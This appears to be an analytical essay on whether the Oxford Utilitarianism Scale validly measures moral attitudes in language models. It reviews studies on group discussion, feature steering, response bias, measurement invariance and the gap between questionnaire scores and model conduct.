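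The results also varied by type of dilemma. Groups were more accepting of both lethal and non-lethal harm in dilemmas based on historical events. In another set, which compared harmful actions with harmful omissions, only Qwen3 and QwQ became significantly more accepting of harmful actions. Qwen2.5 became less accepting, and the other three did not change significantly. The printed results for Qwen3 and QwQ on harmful actions are identical, including the standard error, so one may be a copying mistake.

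### Which half of the scale moved?

The researchers also had the models answer the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, alone and in groups. The table lists the estimated differences, again in log-odds, with "n.s." for those that were not significant.

| Model | Dilemmas | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | −0.27 (n.s.) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
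| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | −0.23 (n.s.) | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.43 (n.s.) |
| QwQ | 0.69 | −0.77 | 2.61 |

The signs in the last two columns are ambiguous. The paper's caption labels the differences "Group vs. Solo", which would normally mean that a positive number is a higher score in groups. If so, beneficence fell in groups in five of the six models and acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five. But the text labels the same comparison "Solo versus Group" and reports that beneficence rose significantly in groups when the six models were pooled.

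Reversing both columns would resolve the conflict over beneficence, but it would also mean that five models became less accepting of instrumental harm on the questionnaire and more accepting of direct harm in the dilemmas. That is possible, since the questions differ, but it would be surprising. The two columns could also follow different conventions, which would mean that both scores rose in most models. This would fit the rest of the paper best and remove the apparent evidence that the two halves moved in opposite directions.

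The appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Elsewhere the paper describes both a positive estimate for GPT-4.1 and negative estimates for QwQ and Llama 3.3 as shifts towards utilitarianism, so the signs don't reliably indicate the direction of a shift. The table is therefore not reliable evidence that group discussion makes models either more or less impartial.

The sizes of the changes are more useful because they don't depend on the signs. Gemma 3's harm answers changed a great deal, while its beneficence answers hardly changed. In Llama 3.3, the larger change was in beneficence. Neither a single utilitarian attitude that affected both halves equally nor a uniform increase in agreement would produce these differences. This is decent evidence that the halves can change separately in at least two models, but the scale is short, so a large change on one or two statements could account for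 much of a subscale's change.

### Do human groups change in the same way?

Anita Keshmirian, one of the lead researchers on the model study, had earlier found a similar shift in people. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) lists that study's highlights. Groups reached more pro-sacrifice verdicts than individuals did, but discussion did not change what the members thought individually. People went along with a joint verdict they did not necessarily share, and they were less stressed after answering as a group.

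In the printed discussion between models, by contrast, the private ratings stayed as high as the public ones. This is a poor test of whether the models had been persuaded, because the request for a private rating included the full transcript. A model given its own arguments for a rating of 6 is likely to continue in the same way. Removing the transcript wouldn't help, since the model would have no record of the discussion and would be answering alone again. The human distinction between going along with a group and changing one's mind therefore has no clear equivalent here.

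In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), Marta Rokosz and colleagues looked for the cause of the human shift. They used the CNI model and found that only sensitivity to consequences (C) was higher in groups, while sensitivity to norms was no lower.

The model study also used the CNI dilemmas. With the six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only where acting both led to the better outcome and respected the norm, and only just (p = .045). The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences (C), as in people, but the CNI formulas predict a different pattern. If the other two parameters, N and I, are both .5 and C rises from .2 to .4, the probability of acting for the better outcome goes from .80 to .85 when the norm favours the act, and from .40 to .55 when the norm forbids it. A rise in C should therefore be easiest to see when acting breaks the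 norm, but the pooled models' ratings did not change significantly in those dilemmas. The formulas apply only roughly because they describe choices rather than seven-point ratings, but the result is weak evidence that models and people shift for the same reason.

The published abstract of *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* concludes that the models differ from people and from one another. Some groups seemed less sensitive to norms and others more impartial. These profiles are not very stable. The paper describes GPT-4.1 as generally deontological but willing to break a rule when the benefit is large, while the poster calls it an impartial utilitarian. The increase in acceptance of direct harm is much better supported than any explanation for it.

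### Steering a model's internal features

Steering changes a model's computation directly, whereas group discussion changes the text the model reads. Researchers identify patterns of internal activity, called features, that tend to appear with a particular topic, then strengthen or weaken them while the model answers.

The researchers who reversed the harm statements for Llama 70B also steered versions 3.1 and 3.3 of the model with a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. They first took the ten features most active on the word "moral" and turned each up and down, stopping before the answers became nonsense. Llama 3.1 was much easier to steer than Llama 3.3. Even in Llama 3.1, fewer features moved the harm score than moved the beneficence score.

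They then tried 59 features on Llama 3.3, chosen with words such as "altruism", "dignity" and "greater good", and measured the largest change in the model's answer to each benchmark statement. Answers about instrumental harm again changed much less than answers about beneficence. At first sight, this fits the two-dimensional view's prediction. The researchers conclude that Llama 3.3 has deeply embedded principles against causing harm.

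The gap could also arise because an answer that a model gives with near certainty is harder to move than one on which it is divided, whatever the subject. If a model only ever answers 2 or 6, and steering triples the odds of a 6, then a starting probability of 50% rises to 75% and the average score goes up by a full point. A starting probability of 5% rises to about 14%, and the average goes up by only about a third of a point. The older Llama 3 70B had scored near the midpoint on beneficence but much lower on harm, so a gap of this kind is quite likely. Comparing changes in log-odds instead of average scores would largely remove the problem.

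The features are also hard to interpret, because their automatically generated labels had little to do with their effects. Of two features labelled as being about fairness, one might change the answers considerably and the other hardly at all. We therefore can't conclude that strengthening a model's "altruism" made it more impartial. The researchers also chose every feature by moral keyword, so the experiment doesn't show whether features unrelated to morality would have changed the answers just as much.

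Reversing the statements further weakens the idea of a deeply embedded principle. The reversal switched most of Llama 3.3's answers to supporting harm and made them easier to steer, but a principle against harming the one should have held in both versions. The model's disagreement with statements that recommend harm resisted steering, which is narrower than a principle against the harm itself.

### Telling a model what it believes

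In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) assigned moral views to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and several small open models. In one condition, the prompt described the model's moral outlook by stating that it agreed with six statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, or that it disagreed with all six. The model then took the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

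Models scored 1.05 points further to the economic right and 4.01 points more authoritarian when they had supposedly agreed with the statements than when they had supposedly disagreed. The difference in authoritarianism grew to 5.36 points when the models predicted the answers of another person with that outlook, and all 12 models shifted in the same direction. So models adapt their political answers to an assigned moral profile, and adapt them more when the profile belongs to someone else.

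We can't tell from this study which half of utilitarianism caused the shift, because every model had to accept all six statements or reject all six. Three of the statements concern beneficence (the leg, the kidney and equal concern for everyone) and three concern harm (harming an innocent person, political oppression and torture). In Kahane's terms, the experiment compares "utilitarians" with "deontologists" and leaves out the "impartials" and "instrumentalists", who each accept only one half.

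The harm statements may well cause most of the social shift. Accepting temporary political oppression and the torture of innocent people already sounds authoritarian, but giving away a kidney does not. The two halves might even have opposite effects, just as Democrats and Republicans differed in opposite directions on them in the original American sample.

Yuan and colleagues consider the result robust because a second set of questions, made up of six historical dilemmas, also moved the models to the right and towards authoritarianism. One dilemma asked whether to throw ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat. But the balance between the economic and social shifts was quite different, at 2.35 and 1.95 points. When the prompt simply told models that they strongly endorsed or rejected utilitarianism, the models agreed much less on the direction of the shift. The specific statements seem to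 matter more than the moral theory they are meant to represent.

A group of human participants showed a similar pattern. Those who mostly accepted the utilitarian option in the historical dilemmas were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected it. But none of these dilemmas involves making demanding sacrifices for distant strangers, so this comparison can't isolate impartial beneficence either.

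A better experiment would give models all four combinations of views and then test them on statements from the scale that were not in the prompt. If telling a model that it accepts demanding duties to strangers also made it more willing to accept torture, the two halves of the scale would be connected in its answers. Yuan and colleagues measured only political positions, so their results do not show whether this happens.

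### How fixed is the rejection of harm?

The main evidence for two separate dimensions in models comes from the unequal changes in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 during group discussion. Steering adds a little support, though the problem of near-certain answers weakens it. Together, these results make it unwise to infer a model's beneficence from its attitude to harm, but they don't show that the two are as independent in models as they are in most people.

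Llama 3.3 kept disagreeing with the original harm statements under steering, and most of the models in CORDA usually declined to push someone even under rules that required it. Yet a few rounds of discussion between copies of a model made direct harm more acceptable to them. These findings are compatible because a rating can rise from 2 to 3 without changing what the model would choose. The reversed statements are a more serious problem for the view that models reject harm on principle, because the model's answers to them crossed to the other side of the scale without any discussion or steering.

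## Whether a scale validated on people measures the same thing in a language model

Kahane and colleagues found that people who reject instrumental harm tend to feel slightly more sympathy for others. That correlation describes differences among 282 people. It doesn't show that GPT-4, which scored only 2.04 on instrumental harm, will give sympathetic answers to other questions, or what else would change if a developer trained a model to score lower. Two traits can be correlated across a population without changing together in any one member. Skilled typists, for example, are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

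Language models also fall outside the scale's intended population. Oshiro and colleagues stress that the scale is for people who have not studied the arguments about utilitarianism, and they quote its developers' remark that with an expert "you can just ask them". Models train on a great deal of text about moral philosophy, so they are closer to philosophers than to lay people in this respect. But asking philosophers works because they have settled views to report, and a model may not have one.

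### Measurement invariance

Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance, just as comparing countries does: respondents with the same underlying attitude must give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the standard model of how an attitude produces an answer:

answer to a statement = intercept + loading × attitude + noise

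The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept reflects how readily respondents agree with the statement whatever their attitude. Suppose that for the statement about giving away spare money, people have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1. Someone whose attitude is 3.6 will answer 3.6 on average. If chat training makes models more likely to agree with charitable statements, their intercept might be 1.5, and a model with the same attitude and loading would answer 5.1 on average. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model is far more impartial than the person. If the loading for models were zero, their answers would carry no information about the attitude.

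To establish invariance, researchers would need answers from many people and many models. They would first check whether the statements form the same two groups in both samples, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. Equal loadings are enough to compare how the subscales relate to other measures. Comparing average scores, as Marraffini and colleagues did with each model and the lay average, also requires equal intercepts.

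Finding enough models to validate the scale is difficult. Oshiro and colleagues required at least 400 participants for each translation of the scale. Asking one model 400 times does not produce independent responses, a limitation Himmelreich acknowledges in his own trolley experiments. A researcher could have one model play 400 different characters, but the results might depend on the choice of characters. Public websites list thousands of models, but many are modified copies of a few originals.

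Similar averages in people and a model don't show that a scale measures the same thing in both. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on such questionnaires usually lie near the middle of the scale, and very simple response habits also produce scores there. GPT-4's beneficence score almost matches the lay average, but a program with no moral outlook that answered 4 to every item would also score within a third of a standard deviation of that average.

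### What eleven models can show

The Greatest Good Benchmark has usable scores on both subscales for 11 models, which is enough to calculate a correlation across models. It comes to .30. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size for any correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + .30) / (1 − .30)) = .31

standard error = 1 / √(11 − 3) = .35

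Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from −.37 to .76. The table compares this result with those from the two human samples, and also shows the result with each Google model left out in turn.

| Sample | Correlation between the subscales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 282 lay people | .14 | .02 to .25 |
| 81 moral philosophers | .75 | .64 to .83 |
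| 11 models | .30 | −.37 to .76 |
| Without Gemini 1.5 Pro | .13 | −.54 to .70 |
| Without Gemini 1.0 Pro | .53 | −.16 to .87 |

The interval for the correlation across the 11 models includes the correlations for both lay people and philosophers, so the models could resemble either group or neither. Leaving out one model can lower the correlation to the value for lay people or raise it above .5.

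Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes independent cases. The 11 models come from six developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. With only six independent cases, the interval around .30 would run from about −.68 to .89. Narrowing the interval to .1 either way would take about 320 independent models.

A positive correlation could also come from a general tendency to agree or disagree with statements, which raises or lowers both subscale scores together. If the two attitudes were unrelated and this tendency accounted for 30% of the variance between models on each subscale, the subscales would correlate at .30.

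### Answering habits

The tendency is much stronger on some questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in which nearly half the items are reversed. For example, "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Someone who answers according to content will agree with one and disagree with the other, while someone who favours one end of the scale will answer both the same way.

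Average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −.82 among about 21,000 people and at +.68 among the models. Under the researchers' statistical model, response bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, the bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. Five models answered every item with the same number.

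This kind of bias makes a scale look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues added 24 questionnaires and behavioural tasks that measure risk-taking. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were consistent enough that a psychologist would normally infer a coherent trait. On measures with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, the consistency fell to about zero. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has no reversed items, so models' consistent answers to it are very weak evidence that it measures anything coherent in them.

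Meyer and colleagues also reversed the answer options for every item, as some of the Greatest Good Benchmark's instructions do, but apparent consistency still depended on the proportion of reverse-scored items. They suggest reversing the options for only half the items, but have not tested this.

The reversed harm statements that Erisken and colleagues wrote are a better check. Suppose a model answers 2 to a statement endorsing harm and 2 to a statement endorsing the opposite choice. Meyer and colleagues' formulas separate the attitude from the bias:

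attitude = 4 + (2 − 2)/2 = 4

bias = (2 + 2)/2 − 4 = −2

The original statement alone would give this model a harm score of 2, a clear rejection. Scoring it together with the reversed statement gives a neutral attitude and a strong tendency to disagree. The formulas would give the same result for a model that had considered both choices and objected to each. Erisken and colleagues found that the models' short explanations followed the logic of the reversed statements, which makes simple misreading unlikely. They still doubt that this kind of benchmark can conclusively measure most models' attitude to instrumental harm.

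The 81–90% figure does not apply directly to the moral scale, because Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, and their panel included many small models. Bias was lower in the ten proprietary models, though still higher than in people. If bias were equally dominant in the benchmark, the two subscales should correlate at .81 or more even if the underlying attitudes were unrelated, but .81 lies above the top of the interval. So either bias matters less in the benchmark or the underlying attitudes are negatively correlated.

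### Socially desirable answers

A tendency to give socially desirable answers could explain why so many models endorse beneficence and reject harm. Agreeing to donate a kidney sounds generous and agreeing to torture an innocent person sounds cruel, so a model that favoured respectable answers would score high on beneficence and low on harm without weighing anyone's interests. A general tendency to agree or disagree can't explain the pattern, because it would move both scores in the same direction.

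There is good evidence of this tendency on other questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers shifted towards the desirable end of a trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. It also grew as a model answered more items in one conversation, apparently because it became clearer that the questions were a test. The Greatest Good Benchmark presented one statement at a time, which should have reduced the effect. Its results for capable models also fit the explanation poorly, since GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus had the lowest beneficence scores.

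Social desirability also complicates attempts to repeat the human research on models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation in their scores. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other leaned towards socially desirable answers. These two properties explain only part of the dimension, which appeared across questionnaires on very different subjects.

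One of them was the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which includes a standard measure of empathic concern. Scores on the index correlated with the shared dimension at .95. If a researcher found that models with low harm scores also had high empathy scores, as people do, the result might reflect only where the models fall on this dimension. Empathic concern is a trait that may help explain a person's moral view, but a model's empathy score may largely measure how willing the model is to describe itself as having feelings.

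### Familiar statements and human groupings

The scale's nine statements have been online since 2018, so models' training data may include them, along with discussions of what they measure. But memorised wording does not seem to be the main problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reworded questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values and gave both versions to 17 models and 150 people. Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as the people. They were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

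The benchmark's 90 added statements support the same conclusion, since the open models tested on both sets scored similarly on the new statements and the original nine. But new wording cannot remove a model's familiarity with the theory. A model can recognise a new statement about sacrificing the few for the many as a question about utilitarianism, and respond to what it has learned about that debate.

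Models' answers fall into the same groups as people's on some questionnaires but not others, and the result also depends on the task researchers give the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which the human groupings fitted models' answers poorly, for values as well as personality. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models used as substitutes for human survey respondents. On a work performance questionnaire, all 30 models that yielded a stable solution reproduced the human grouping better than chance. On a work engagement questionnaire, the match looked even closer, but random groupings would have matched almost as well, and only 27 of 37 models did better than chance.

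A model that can imitate a varied set of respondents may reproduce the human correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm because it has learned how people answer. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but it wouldn't show that the model's own two scores reflect separate attitudes. None of these studies tested the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Pascual-Soler and colleagues confirmed the scale's invariance across three Spanish-speaking countries, but nobody has confirmed it between people and models.

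### The mouse experiment

A scale could fail these tests and still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Predicting behavior from such scores is difficult even in people. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had students judge ten hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas online and brought them to a laboratory one or two weeks later. The students saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Unknown to the students, the machine delivered no shocks.

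The 192 students' answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues had another 83 students only imagine the mouse experiment, and these students were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those who faced the real cages. Many people who would reject the sacrifice on paper might therefore accept it in practice.

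Students who favoured the sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas scored higher on psychopathy (.24) and slightly lower on empathic concern (−.14), much as in earlier surveys. So a moral measure can correlate as expected with other questionnaires and still fail to predict a choice. The 2015 surveys had also failed to predict small real donations.

The experiment does not show that hypothetical judgments are useless. Shocking a mouse differs greatly from killing a person, and someone might reasonably hold that people have rights that mice lack. Each student also made only one real choice, which is a noisy measure of any general tendency, although the researchers had planned the sample to detect fairly small effects. In a commentary, Bialek (2019) rejects the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*,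 Colman, Gold and Pulford note that they had already compared hypothetical and real decisions in earlier studies, so the mouse experiment is not the only evidence on the question.

### Models' stated values and their conduct

Jung and colleagues ran the closest equivalent study for models. They compared models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures values such as care, fairness and respect for authority, with the advice the models gave on realistic dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a user asked whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. GPT-4o rated how far each response supported each value. Models that endorsed a value more strongly on the questionnaire were not reliably more likely to support it in their advice.

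The mismatch was worse for prejudice. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more stereotyped language in reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to show more racial bias when recommending neighbourhoods. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Similarly, for instrumental harm, a statement about torturing an innocent person could trigger safety training, while a request to plan hospital budgets could fail to, because it may involve harming some patients to help others without using any alarming words.

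As in the study with mice, the questionnaires had the expected relations with one another. Models that scored higher on sexism, for instance, also scored higher on racism (a correlation of .47). Such agreement is therefore poor evidence that a questionnaire predicts conduct. But the comparison with conduct covered only 16 models, so a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .5 either way, and each questionnaire had only one matching task. The study gives no reason to trust the scores as predictions, but it can't rule out a moderate link for any particular moral value.

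A model's choices can also change when it makes them one at a time. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave 11 models, most of them a year or more old, text versions of an experiment in which a participant can keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. The models kept almost nothing in the single-decision versions, £0.36 or £0.55 on average, but kept £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to £8.14.

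In the last version, the models also read descriptions of how the victim's hand moved after each shock. They kept £4.86 on average, compared with £7.31 in the otherwise similar version without these descriptions. The reduction was statistically significant in only four models. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in any version, so the change of format does not affect every model.

The wording of the question may explain part of the shift. Models were asked what they would choose to do in the single-decision versions, and how much they chose to spend on this trial in the sequential ones. The second question calls for a number and makes spending a moderate amount each time seem natural. The money was also imaginary, so keeping it is weak evidence of selfishness. Still, a researcher who had seen only the single-decision answers would have called nearly all of these models generous.

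The comparison with people is less clear. The paper's introduction says that people kept less money when the other person's pain was real, but its results section says that they kept more as the situation became more concrete. Bostyn and colleagues' summary of the original experiment supports the second version. If that is right, vivid consequences made people more selfish but some models more generous.

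### Consistency within one moral outlook

Even without a change of task, a model may not apply a moral view consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small open models on four scenarios. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in deontological, utilitarian and virtue terms. They translated the replies into formal logic and counted contradictions between replies to questions of the same type.

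For the deontological questions, 9 of 36 pairs of replies (25%) conflicted. The paper reports 22% for the utilitarian questions, but its figures for the individual scenarios add up to 7 of 36, or 19%. Its headline figure of 78% (7 of 9 pairs) is for the single scenario with the most conflicts, in which someone lies to their dying mother about her husband's death.

These rates probably overstate the inconsistency. In one question about the mother, the argument is that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, it is that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both questions sound deontological, but they concern opposite choices and give opposing reasons. In the example the researchers analyse, Llama 3.1 8B first replies that the answer depends on motives and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would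 find these replies vague but compatible. The study does suggest that small models repeat whichever consideration is in the question, which would also help explain why reversing the harm statements changes their scores so much.

### The case for using the scale anyway

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison is a strong objection to claiming that a low score reveals a model's aversion to harm, but a weaker one to using the scale only to record what a model tells people. If a chatbot tells users that keeping money they don't need is wrong, that matters whether or not any attitude lies behind the answer, because people may act on it.

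For this purpose, researchers can use the nine statements without showing that they measure a single trait in models, but they need to ask about them the way users would. Few users ask for a number from 1 to 7, and Jung and colleagues argue that open-ended questions would better reflect ordinary use. Reporting the answer to each statement separately would also be more informative than an average, since an average harm score doesn't show users that a model opposes torture but accepts collateral damage.

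The scale also reveals differences between models that sacrificial dilemmas would miss, however many were used. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro had very similar harm scores, but their beneficence scores were 2.67 points apart. Someone who asked both models how much people owe to distant strangers could have received different advice.

Subtracting the harm score from the beneficence score removes some of the response bias, because a general tendency to agree raises both scores. Lay people score 0.34 points higher on beneficence than on harm. Ten of the 11 models scored at least 1.6 points higher, and only Claude 3 Opus, with a gap of 0.16, was close to lay people. Most of the models therefore separated the two halves of utilitarianism more sharply than the average person does. This cannot show that they care about strangers, because the subtraction does not remove socially desirable answering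 or a special sensitivity to words about harm.

To test whether the scores predict what models do, researchers could borrow a design from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), in which a model states how far it holds a value and then chooses between an action that supports the value and one that goes against it. For the Oxford scale, models could divide a charity budget between local and distant causes, or decide whether to approve a policy that harms a few people and helps many. If models with higher beneficence scores gave more to distant causes across many such tasks, the scale would help predict their conduct, even if it measured something different in them than in people.
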